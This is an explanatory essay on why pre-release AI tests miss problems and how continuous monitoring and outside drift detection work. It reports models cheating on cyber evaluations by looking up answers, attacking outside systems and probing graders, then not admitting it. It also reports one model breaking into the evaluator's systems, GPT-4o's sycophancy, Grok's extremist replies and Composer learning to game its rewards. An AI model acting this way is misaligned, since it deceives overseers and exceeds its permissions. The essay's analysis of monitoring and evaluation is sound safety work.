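The models cheated without being prompted to. They looked up answers online, attacked systems outside the task, probed the evaluation software for answers, and sometimes guessed. If the runs were independent, chance could easily explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but would rarely produce a gap as wide as the one between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability. It thinks a model's training matters more, but five models from two companies are too few to settle the question.

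The rates are lower bounds, because AISI used an AI monitor that may have missed some cases. When asked, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Their written reasoning often did not mention it either.

A test that counts only correct answers does not distinguish successful cheating from skill. Evaluators would overestimate the model's hacking ability and miss its willingness to break rules, which may be the more serious fault in an agent with access to a company's files. AISI reviews transcripts by hand as well as with the monitor. National Law Review's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They “Cheat”* notes that, to the best of AISI's knowledge, no undetected cheating affected the results it reported.

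In one run, a faulty test revealed a fault in the model. AISI had misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, ran code on an outside service, and tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems from there, which set off a security alert. AISI had not planned to test how a model reacts to an impossible task. Human workers get impossible tasks fairly often, so developers should probably test for this deliberately.

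### Tests built from real use

Defenders of testing can reply that these are mostly faults of artificial tests, and that developers should build tests from real use. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test questions from past usage or a small trial with real users. A developer could take a random sample of old conversations, remove personal details, have the new model answer the last message in each, and count the bad answers. Because the messages come from real users, the test would be less narrow and would give the model few signs that it is being tested. The developer could also compare the predicted failure rate with the rate after release to learn how far to trust the next prediction.

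Developers already use real records in some of their tests. Anthropic seeds some scenarios with transcripts of its staff's work and adds realistic computer infrastructure. Kumari reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described how it had tested its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents.

Replayed conversations contain the old model's earlier replies, and the new model might have led the user somewhere else after the first message. A simulated user can respond to whatever the new model says, but is less realistic. Using both methods would help, because one may reveal faults that the other misses.

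Agent sessions are harder to replay than chatbot conversations. To repeat a session in which an agent sorted somebody's email, the developer has to build a mock mailbox, and any flaw in it may let the agent detect the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from models to systems to groups of agents adds many more sources of variation to the results (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

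Past conversations also underrepresent rare, high-stakes situations. A random sample of office chats will contain very few cases in which an agent discovers a fraud or learns that its operator is about to shut it down. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models, it chose simulated crises over ordinary use because simulations are likely to catch behaviour that seldom appears in testing with real users.

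Only some organisations can build these tests, because they require records of past conversations with users. A company launching its first chatbot has none, and a developer that only publishes model weights does not see how people use them. Outside evaluators depend on the developer for the data, and users may reasonably object to anyone sharing their medical questions. Without the data, evaluators can still write harder questions and longer conversations, but they are less likely to match the mix that real users produce.

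Old conversations also come from users of an older model. If the new model is much better at chemistry, it may attract chemists, and perhaps a few people who want to poison someone, who had no reason to use the older one. Jones and colleagues note that a trial with real users helps match the test to actual use but does not deal with changes over time.

A developer can act on its doubts without a perfect test. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards after they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

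## The argument that static tests miss change after deployment

Better tests would find more of the faults that a system has on the day of its release, but they would not find a fault that arrives a month later. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that many of the most consequential behaviours of AI systems emerge only after deployment, as data, users and uses change. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

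1. A static test describes one version of a system under one set of conditions.
2. After release, the version or the conditions change.
3. Some of these changes alter the risk.
4. The original test cannot register them.
5. A pass therefore loses value as evidence over time.

The argument is mostly sound, but it is easy to take its last two steps further than they go.

### What the five steps establish

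A test describes the version that the testers had. Testers usually hope the results will carry over to similar versions, and the results often do, but someone has to show that the differences don't matter. There are documented cases of systems and conditions changing after release, and of such changes altering the risk, although many changes are harmless and some make a system safer.

Step 4 is ambiguous because "test" can mean either a result or a set of questions. A result from March can't show what happened in April, but the developer can put the March questions to the April version, and different answers may reveal the change. So the argument is an objection to relying on an old result, and to periodic retesting only where the old questions are the wrong ones.

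A pass also loses its value through change rather than age alone. If a hospital runs a downloaded model on its own computers and uses it for the same task every day, a two-year-old test may still describe it well. Age matters mainly to people who can't see what has changed. If an outsider estimates a 10% chance each month of a change big enough to invalidate a pass, the chance that the pass still holds is 53% after six months (0.9⁶) and 28% after a year. A developer with a complete log of its own changes doesn't have to guess about them.

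Test results that reveal a danger tend to stay relevant longer than reassuring ones. AISI's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could take over a simulated corporate network will stay relevant for as long as anyone can use that version, because better tools would only make the attack easier. Claude Opus 4.6 failed the same task ten times, but that result could become outdated as soon as somebody writes a better program for steering the model.

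### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known early evidence of change after release comes from 2023, when many ChatGPT users were convinced that GPT-4, then its most capable model, had got worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, using the dated copies that OpenAI offered to developers. In one test, they asked each version whether each of 500 numbers was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%.

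Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), computer scientists at Princeton, found a flaw in the test. All 500 numbers were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite" (not prime). They tried 500 composite numbers and got the reverse result, as they reported in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology). The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Even when GPT-4 listed the possible divisors, it usually just asserted that none of them worked.

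They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but found no evidence that it had lost capabilities. A chatbot acquires its capabilities in a long and expensive first stage of training. Developers then regularly adjust its behaviour through fine-tuning, which is much cheaper. Fine-tuning can bring out or suppress a capability, so a model may stop doing something it could still do if the user asked differently.

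Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to the test. On the revised test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, when it called almost 99% of the numbers composite. The March version now appears to have done better than guessing, because it correctly identified about 70% of the composites and nearly all the primes.

However, the two teams chose their composites differently. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30, so that a model couldn't get the answer from the last digit. Chen and colleagues sampled from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called these numbers composite and everything else prime would score about 84% on the revised test, almost exactly what the March version scored. The revised test is therefore still weak evidence that GPT-4 could ever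 check for primes, or that it later lost the ability, though the similar score doesn't prove that GPT-4 used this shortcut.

A change in behaviour can be serious even if capability stays the same. The June version of GPT-4 did not follow an instruction to think step by step, and its average answer on the primes test shrank from 638 characters to about 4. The share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this happened because the newer version added text around the code, not because the code was wrong. A person could delete the extra text, but a company's product that ran the output automatically would have broken.

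Some of the changes probably reduced risk. Chen and colleagues also asked 100 sensitive questions, such as how to make money while breaking the law. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June, while the rate for the older GPT-3.5 rose from 2% to 8%. Someone who knew only that OpenAI had updated both models could not have told which one had become more willing to answer.

The study found all of this by retesting, which was possible because OpenAI had kept copies of both versions. According to AI as Normal Technology, OpenAI kept such copies for only a few months.

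### New weights and new instructions

Two years later, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out new weights on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day, and the updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

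OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers on several measures and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

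OpenAI tested the combined update too. Its standard question sets gave generally good results, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to release the update. It monitored early use and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours.

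GPT-4o is therefore weak evidence that tests can't keep up with change. Tests of the previous version couldn't have detected the problem, but OpenAI tested the new version too and still missed it. A sycophancy test might have caught it in April, and OpenAI has since said it is adding one to its release process.

Changing a system's instructions can have effects just as large and takes much less work than training new weights. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update to the code around Grok, the xAI chatbot that replies to posts on X, gave the chatbot an old set of instructions. These included not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct, matching the tone of the post it was answering, and keeping the conversation engaging. The next day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*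 (2025) quotes xAI as saying that the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot.

xAI's staff noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July, though anyone reading X could see them too. The company said that it normally tests both the underlying model and the finished bot, with its instructions, before releasing changes. Its explanation gave no results of such tests for this update. To find the cause, xAI ran experiments in which it took instructions out and compared the replies. The same experiments could have revealed the problem before release if somebody had known that the instructions had changed.

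xAI blamed the instructions and said that the underlying model had nothing to do with it. Elon Musk, who runs the company, was less sure. On 12 July, in a post quoted by Maginative, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through Grok's instructions, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". If he was right, the model already had a tendency towards extremist replies and the old instructions brought it out. Another chatbot with the same instructions might only have been rude.

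### Unchanged weights, different answers

A developer can also change a model's answers by accident through the machines and software that run it. In August 2025, Anthropic introduced three such faults into its Claude service, which it describes in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025):

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer inputs. The fault affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. After a routine change on 29 August in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers, the share reached 16% in the worst hour.
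- From 25 August, a misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into computer code.
- From about the same date, a fault in the software that prepares a model to run on Google's chips sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration.

Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints, and it didn't open an investigation until late August. It started withdrawing the faulty changes on 2 September and announced on its public status page on 12 September that it had identified the causes (Anthropic, *Model output quality*, 2025). The detection delay for the first fault was therefore at least three weeks.

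Anthropic's own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited the company's engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. In early August, even a benchmark run on the live service would probably have missed the misrouted requests. If every misrouted request had produced a wrong answer, a score of 80% would have fallen by about 0.6 points. On a 500-question benchmark, such a score typically varies by nearly 2 points through chance alone.

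These faults made Claude's answers worse, though Anthropic does not report that the answers became more dangerous. But a similar routing mistake could send requests to a server without the right safety filter, and testing a copy of the model elsewhere would not reveal the mistake. Anthropic said it would start running evaluations continuously on the systems its customers use.

Anthropic had similar trouble in spring 2026 with Claude Code, a program in which Claude writes and edits software. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three more changes. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude does before answering. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's record of its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. On 16 April, it told Claude to keep its answers short. Anthropic had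 tested that instruction for several weeks and found no loss of quality, but one test in a broader set it ran later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April.

None of these changes affected the API, which outside developers use to send requests directly to the model. An evaluator who tested Claude through the API in early April would have correctly found nothing wrong with the model, but would have missed the problem in the Claude Code product, where people using the same model were complaining that it had become forgetful.

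A developer can use the same settings to make a system more capable. When Anthropic raised the default amount of reasoning again on 7 April, everyone who had kept the default setting got a better coding agent without new training. The elicitation research cited by AISI found that better prompts and tools can also bring large gains.

A model that could not carry out an attack in January may be able to do it in June with the same weights but new tools. A developer can retest the model whenever it releases a new tool of its own. But customers also build agents around models, and anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can connect it to any tool without telling the developer.

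### Changes outside the company

A system can start to behave differently even if its developer changes nothing. In July 2025, people asked Grok 4, which xAI had just launched, for its surname. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model has no surname, so it searched the web and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". A tester who asked the same question in June could not have got that answer, because the meme came from an incident in July. But the incident happened shortly before Grok 4's launch, so a test at release might have caught the problem.

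xAI disclosed another problem at the same time. When people asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", it sometimes searched for what xAI or Musk had said about the subject and aligned its answer with that. Both problems involved a web search, but only the surname answer depended on new material online. Musk had been posting his opinions for years, so a tester could have found his influence in June. xAI dealt with both by adjusting Grok's instructions.

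New attacks are harder to classify, because they usually exploit an old weakness. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016, as an example of unintended use after deployment. Users deliberately got Tay to post racist abuse, and did so quickly enough that Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Better testers might have anticipated this, so Tay was at least partly a failure of test coverage.

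But testers can't think of every trick that people will invent in the following years, and the risk also changes as a known trick spreads. FAR.AI spent $58 finding a way past Grok 4.5's safeguards. If somebody posted a method like that on a forum, everyone else could use it for free. Attackers are also likely to know about a new trick before the developer does.

New uses of a model can raise its risk even without an attack. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI says one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started to ask ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. Its release tests did include questions about suicide and health, but the safety tests that could block a launch focused on harm by malicious users. A flattering reply may do much more damage when someone asks whether to stop taking their medication than when they ask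 about a poem.

A change in what people ask can change the overall failure rate even if the model answers every question as it did before. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 1% of requests for personal advice and to 0.01% of everything else. If personal advice makes up 2% of requests, about 3 answers in 10,000 are harmful. If it grows to 10% of requests, about 11 in 10,000 are. A developer who reran the release test with the original mix of questions would still find about 3 in 10,000.

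### Systems that learn from their users

Retesting depends on having a fixed version to test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that developers normally train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and release it. Users' conversations may help train the next version, but they don't alter the current one. On this view, an evaluation therefore stays valid until the developer releases an update.

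Memory features don't change this, because they leave the weights unchanged. When a chatbot recalls a user's name, it is reading a stored note, which the user or the company can delete. But memory can still affect behaviour. OpenAI found that it sometimes made GPT-4o's flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. After a year, the same chatbot may behave noticeably differently for two people, and a tester who opens a new account won't see either version. Testers could partly address this by writing realistic memories and loading them before the test.

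In continual learning, a model's weights change as people use it. The Oxford Martin article imagines a coding assistant that updates itself whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. When it refuses a request, many users push back, and most of them have legitimate reasons. The assistant gradually learns to give in to people who push back, without anyone attacking it or deciding to loosen its safeguards. An attacker who pretends to be a security professional then has a better chance of succeeding than before. The same weights hold the assistant's coding skills and its tendency to refuse, so training on one can damage the other.

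The developer of such an assistant could save a copy and test it, but by the time the results arrived, customers would be using a changed version. If the assistant kept learning during the test, it might learn how to pass. The article suggests limits on how far a model may drift from its tested state, with an automatic retest when it exceeds them, but acknowledges that nobody has fully developed the idea. Researchers might also check whether the parts of the network that produce refusals remain intact after each update, but existing methods for studying a model's internal workings mostly assume that the model does not change.

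According to the January 2026 article, the most capable models did not yet learn continually at scale and probably would not for some time. Most business systems don't learn automatically from corrections either, according to *Next AI advantage will be continuous improvement*, an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times. But Composer, a widely discussed coding agent from the software company Cursor, has moved a long way in that direction. Daily Dose of Data Science reports that in March 2026 Cursor described how it retrains Composer on live use, producing a new version as often as every five hours.

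According to *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL*, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns their reactions into rewards and updates its model's weights. It trains on real sessions because it finds programmers much harder to simulate than their computers. After updating the weights, Cursor runs a set of evaluations and releases the new version if the results look good.

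According to a summary by daily.dev, Composer's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Composer also learned to cheat, avoiding bad scores by issuing broken commands or by asking unnecessary questions to put off making an edit. These habits emerged from training on live use, so testing the earlier version would not have revealed them.

Composer does not quite fit the Oxford Martin description, because each version is frozen until the next one replaces it. Cursor can test every version, though only with tests that fit within its five-hour release cycle. Outside evaluators would struggle to keep up. In the fifteen weeks between the release of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Concordia AI's assessment of it, Cursor could have released about 500 versions of Composer.

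### How much retesting can catch

Fixed weights do not change by themselves, so a test of a downloaded model can remain useful for years. But this protects only conclusions about the weights, and a deployed system can behave differently for other reasons. Anthropic's users got worse answers in August 2025 although the weights had not changed, and Grok 4 answered with a surname it had found on the web.

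A more practical reply is that developers can retest whenever they change something, but this works only if they realise that they have made a relevant change. At xAI, the change was in code that ran before a post reached Grok, and at Anthropic, one of the changes was a routine adjustment to how traffic was distributed. A rule requiring retesting only after new training would have missed both. Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, which is closer to what the argument requires.

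Outsiders can't retest after a change they don't know about. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it explained too little about what had changed in its release notes. To be sure of catching such an update, an independent evaluator would have to test ChatGPT on a schedule.

The objection that several famous cases were coverage failures is largely correct. OpenAI tested a version of GPT-4o before release but asked it the wrong questions. Grok's instructions and Claude Code's settings were also available to test before release. These cases support better release tests at least as much as they support monitoring, so they are poor evidence that testing can't work. The growing use of AI for personal advice is a better example, even though it did less visible damage, because no test at release could have shown how people would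 later use the product.

The published cases don't show which kind of change is more common. Companies write detailed explanations when their own mistakes embarrass them in public, but have less reason to when criminals quietly find a new trick. In most of these cases, though, people discovered the problem through use, even when the developer had tested the change first.

| Change | Example | When retesting can catch it |
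|---|---|---|
| **New weights** | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Before release, if the tests cover the behaviour that changed |
| **New instructions** | Grok, July 2025 | Before release, if the developer tests the whole system after every relevant code change |
| **Serving faults** | Claude, August 2025 | Soon after they start, if sensitive tests run on the live service |
| **Tools and settings** | Claude Code, spring 2026 | Before release for the developer's own tools, but not for tools that others build |
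| **Learning from users** | Composer, 2026 | Before each new version, if the tests are quick enough |
| **New material online** | Grok 4's surname, July 2025 | After the material appears |
| **New attacks** | Tay, 2016 | After testers learn of the attack |
| **New uses** | Personal advice from ChatGPT, by 2025 | After somebody notices the use and writes tests for it |

The first five rows are mostly within the developer's control. If a developer tests the complete system after every change, with broad enough questions, it can catch many of these problems before they reach users and most of the others soon afterwards. It has no such control over the last three rows, or over tools that strangers connect to its models. A developer can add personal advice to its tests only once it knows that people are asking for it, which it usually learns from their conversations.

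## How continuous monitoring works

A company that runs a chatbot can learn from its own logs what people ask and how the chatbot answers. Continuous monitoring turns this into a routine. Suppose the company wants to know how often its chatbot helps people write fraudulent emails. It would go through seven steps:

1. Record events. The company logs each message and answer, along with the model version, the standing instructions and any tools the chatbot used.
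2. Select some of them. It might run a cheap automated check on every conversation and a more careful one on a random 1,000 a day.
3. Classify them. A program or a person decides whether each selected conversation involves fraud.
4. Review the doubtful ones. Trained staff read the conversations that the classifier flagged or was unsure about.
5. Estimate a rate. Analysts work out what share of all conversations involves fraud, allowing for the classifier's mistakes.
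6. Raise an alarm if the rate, or a single very serious case, crosses a limit that the company set in advance.
7. Act, for example by suspending accounts, tightening a filter or withdrawing an update.

A mistake at one step affects all the later ones. If the log leaves out the model version, nobody can trace a rise in fraud to a particular update. If the company selects only conversations that users complained about, it will miss the fraudsters, who presumably had no reason to complain.

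The company also has to define what it is counting before it starts. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS was biased because its rate of false positives differed by race. The developer used the same data to argue that the program was fair by another standard, under which a given score should mean the same thing for every group. A company that hasn't decided whether a sales email full of exaggerations counts as fraud could have the same argument during an emergency.

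Action usually has to be quick, which rules out retraining the whole model. When GPT-4o began flattering its users, OpenAI first changed the model's instructions and then restored the old version. A filter is quicker still because it classifies and acts without waiting for a person. Staff can later review a sample of the blocked answers to see how often the filter was wrong.

### Six things to monitor

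Fraud is only one of many things a company might track. The March 2026 NIST report by Rao and colleagues, known as AI 800-4, sorts monitoring into six categories:

| | Question | What a hospital might track for its chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **Functionality** | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of answers about doses that match the hospital's guidelines |
| **Operational** | Does it provide consistent service? | Failed requests and slow answers |
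| **Human factors** | Is it transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | How often nurses accept a wrong suggestion |
| **Security** | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts to extract patients' records |
| **Compliance** | Does it follow laws and rules? | Whether staff use it only for approved purposes |
| **Large-scale impacts** | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups of patients end up with worse care |

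The categories overlap. Anthropic's server faults in August 2025 were an operational problem, but users experienced them as bad answers.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal staff and two mainly for others, and says about 200 outside experts took part. Its staff also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements and excerpts from the papers into the categories. This is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't measure how well any monitoring method works. The selection of papers also started from a handful that the center's own experts recommended.

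Workshop participants talked relatively more about human factors, while a larger share of the papers dealt with security. Rao and colleagues think this may mean that researchers have neglected how people and AI systems affect each other. For functionality, participants mostly wanted to know how to measure things, whereas for compliance they were less sure what to measure.

Monitoring data can come from automated classifiers, summaries of how people use a product, repeated queries by outsiders, and incident reports. The first two require access to the company's traffic.

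### When most alarms are false

Companies can't pay people to read millions of conversations a day, so they need a classifier to pick out the suspicious ones. Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 95 | 5 |
| **Harmless** | About 10,000 | About 9,990,000 |

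Fewer than 1 in 100 of the alarms are real. The classifier correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless conversations, but there are so many of them that its rare mistakes far outnumber the harmful cases. This is the base-rate problem, which also occurs in medical screening for rare diseases. If the company blocked every flagged conversation, it would interrupt about 10,000 innocent users to stop 95 harmful exchanges. If staff instead spent two minutes reading each flagged conversation, they would need about 340 hours.

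A second classifier can reduce reviewers' load. If it also catches 95% of the harmful conversations it receives and clears 99% of the false alarms, reviewers will get about 90 harmful conversations and 100 harmless ones. This assumes that the two classifiers make different mistakes. If both flag crime novels as harmful, the second will clear far fewer false alarms.

The company can also look for patterns across an account. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a harmless user with 100 conversations has about a 10% chance of at least one flag, but only about a 1 in 6,700 chance of three or more. These figures again assume that mistakes are independent, but a chemistry teacher's harmless questions might trigger three flags in an afternoon because they cover similar topics.

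The number of flags is a very poor estimate of the number of harmful conversations. If the classifier catches a share *c* of harmful conversations and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones, then:

true rate = (share flagged − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

In the example, this gives (0.0010095 − 0.001) / (0.95 − 0.001), or about 1 in 100,000, which is correct. But the answer depends heavily on *f*. If the classifier flagged 0.11% of harmless conversations while the company assumed 0.1%, the formula would give about 1,150 harmful conversations instead of 100.

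A real increase could also go unnoticed. If harmful conversations doubled to 200, flags would rise from 10,095 to 10,190, but a count of that size typically varies by about 100 by chance alone. The company would do better to chart the cases that reviewers have confirmed.

### Spotting a rise

Suppose reviewers read a random 1,000 conversations a day and normally find 10 bad answers, a rate of 1%. Even if that rate never changed, they would find 18 or more on about five days a year by chance, so an alarm set at 18 would often be false. An alarm set at 30 would almost never be false, but it would usually miss a rise to 2%.

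A running-sum control chart, which the statistician E. S. Page described in 1954, gets around this by adding up evidence over several days. Each day, the analyst adds the number of bad answers to the running sum and subtracts an allowance, here 15, which is halfway between the 10 expected at the old rate and the 20 expected at 2%. If the result is negative, the sum goes back to zero. In symbols, with *x* for the day's count:

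new sum = max(0, old sum + *x* − 15)

At the old rate, the sum keeps falling back to zero. At the new rate, it grows by about 5 a day. The company might set the alarm at 10. In this example, the rate doubles at the start of day 3:

| Day | Bad answers | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 11 | 0 |
| **2** | 8 | 0 |
| **3** | 18 | 3 |
| **4** | 21 | 9 |
| **5** | 19 | 13 (alarm) |

With these settings, the chart takes two or three days on average to detect the doubling. If the rate stays at 1% and the cases are independent, the chart raises a false alarm less than once in five years. A lower alarm level would detect the doubling sooner but cause more false alarms.

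The same chart is almost useless for detecting a rise from 1 to 2 in 100,000, because a similar alarm would take about seven years. A random sample of 1,000 a day would contain such a case about once every 100 days before the rise and once every 50 days after it. Reviewers would therefore need 1,000 days to gather as much evidence as they got in one day in the first example.

A classifier can make the chart useful despite its false alarms. In a service with a million conversations a day, 10 of them harmful, the classifier described above would flag 9 or 10 of the harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. Reading all the flagged conversations would take about as much work as reading the random sample, but reviewers would find 9 or 10 harmful cases a day instead of one every 100 days. If the number of harmful conversations doubled, they would find about 19 a day, and a chart could detect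 the rise within days. But this works only for harms that the classifier can recognise. A company also needs the random sample, because reviewers can find common problems in it that nobody has trained a classifier to detect.

The chart also needs a baseline. Participants in the NIST workshops asked whether anyone had established one, and how far performance could move from it before someone should step in. The chart also depends on timely judgements about which answers were bad. Rao and colleagues cite research that these judgements are often late, costly or unavailable in live systems. For example, a reviewer may not notice a wrong answer about a legal deadline until the user loses the case.

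While it waits for those judgements, a company can chart things that need no judgement, such as the languages people write in, the length of conversations or the share of requests the chatbot refuses. Reviewers can use a sudden change in any of these to decide where to look, though it doesn't prove that something has gone wrong.

### Uses that nobody listed

Classifiers and charts are good at counting known problems, but discovering new ones requires looking at how people use the system without a fixed list of problems to check for. Anthropic built Clio for this purpose. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries and gives each group a label, such as "help with tax forms". Analysts can browse the groups without reading anybody's conversation.

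If a group called "whether to stop taking prescribed medication" appeared and then tripled in size, a developer could not tell from the group alone whether the answers were dangerous. The developer could then write tests for the topic or train a classifier to count the dangerous answers.

Rao and colleagues quote several limits that Clio's developers acknowledge. The tool can't determine for certain what a user intended, so a group of questions about lock-picking may come from locksmiths, hobbyists and burglars. Patterns among Claude's users may not hold for another company's product. Leaving more detail out of the summaries protects privacy but makes it harder to find a small group of people doing something dangerous, so Clio is better suited to discovering a popular new use than to catching a single dangerous user.

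### Checking for silent changes from outside

Outside researchers usually can't see a company's logs, but they can repeatedly ask its live service the same questions and check whether the answers change.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports on 20-turn conversations between GPT-5 and an AI model playing a troubled user. The researchers accessed GPT-5 through a model name that OpenAI can redirect to new versions. In October 2025, GPT-5 showed far more helpful behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting professional help, than harmful behaviour, such as flattery or encouraging delusions. In August, the test's creators had found roughly ten times more harmful behaviour than helpful. Different teams ran the two rounds, which could explain some of the difference. But GPT-4o's results were about the same in both, so a real change in GPT-5 is the likelier explanation.

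A model also gives different answers on different days even when nobody has changed it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of ChatGPT by Chen and colleagues, who put the same questions to the same version twice and got different answers 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. If 7 answers in a 100-question test flip at random between right and wrong, the score will typically move by 2 or 3 points.

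This makes small movements on a daily dashboard hard to interpret. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) runs about 100 everyday tasks, such as naming a bird or counting the clothes in a closet, on leading models every day for less than $50. In a trial run, GPT-5.6 Sol's score dipped slightly between 26 and 27 July, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model. The change may have caused the dip, but every model's score varied from day to day during the two weeks studied in August, and none showed a steady trend. The researchers take this variation as a sign that models may improve and degrade after release, but ordinary randomness could explain much of it just as well.

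Cost is another problem. An earlier project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method. Before a model writes a token, it gives every possible token a probability, and some services will return the probabilities of the most likely ones. The researchers sent the letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the probabilities of that token and the most likely alternatives. These probabilities vary a little even when the model stays the same, so the researchers compared averages over many requests. In the laboratory, this method could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

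They then checked 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if the difference between neighbouring days was large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same. No provider confirmed any. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

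Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these probabilities. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) needs only the text of the reply. It uses prompts for which the two most likely first tokens of the reply have almost equal probability. With the service's randomness setting at its lowest, a model normally starts its reply to a given prompt with the same token every time, but for these prompts it switches between the two. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, and the reply then always starts with the same token.

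If an unchanged model chooses each of two tied tokens half the time, three replies to the same prompt will agree a quarter of the time, so agreement on one prompt proves little. With five such prompts, the chance that all five sets of three agree is (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. The researchers sent five prompts to 53 services and collected three replies to each a day for 23 days. At least one such coincidence is likely in more than 1,200 daily checks, but they counted only shifts that lasted at least four days.

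They found eight. One is confirmed by Together AI's public changelog, where the company reported that on 29 January it redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

Some providers may have a reason to hide a switch to a cheaper model, because it saves them money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that they could recognise the test questions and answer only those with the advertised model, or mix replies from both models. Honest providers can also set off false alarms in a sensitive test when they adjust settings that alter the replies, such as the amount of randomness. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses both problems by looking for individual replies that would be very unusual for the advertised model. A new setting tends to shift all the replies together, whereas a provider that secretly sends one request in ten to a cheaper model produces a few odd ones.

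None of these methods shows whether a change made the model more dangerous. A different reply to "x" might come from a harmless software update or from a weakened safeguard. The sensible response to an alarm is to run a proper safety test. An outside evaluator can use the cheap check to decide when that test is worth the money.

### Why incident counts make a poor index

Incident databases collect reports of harm from AI, often from the news. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. It is tempting to conclude that AI became 55% more dangerous, but the number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

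recorded incidents = uses × harm per use × share of harms recorded

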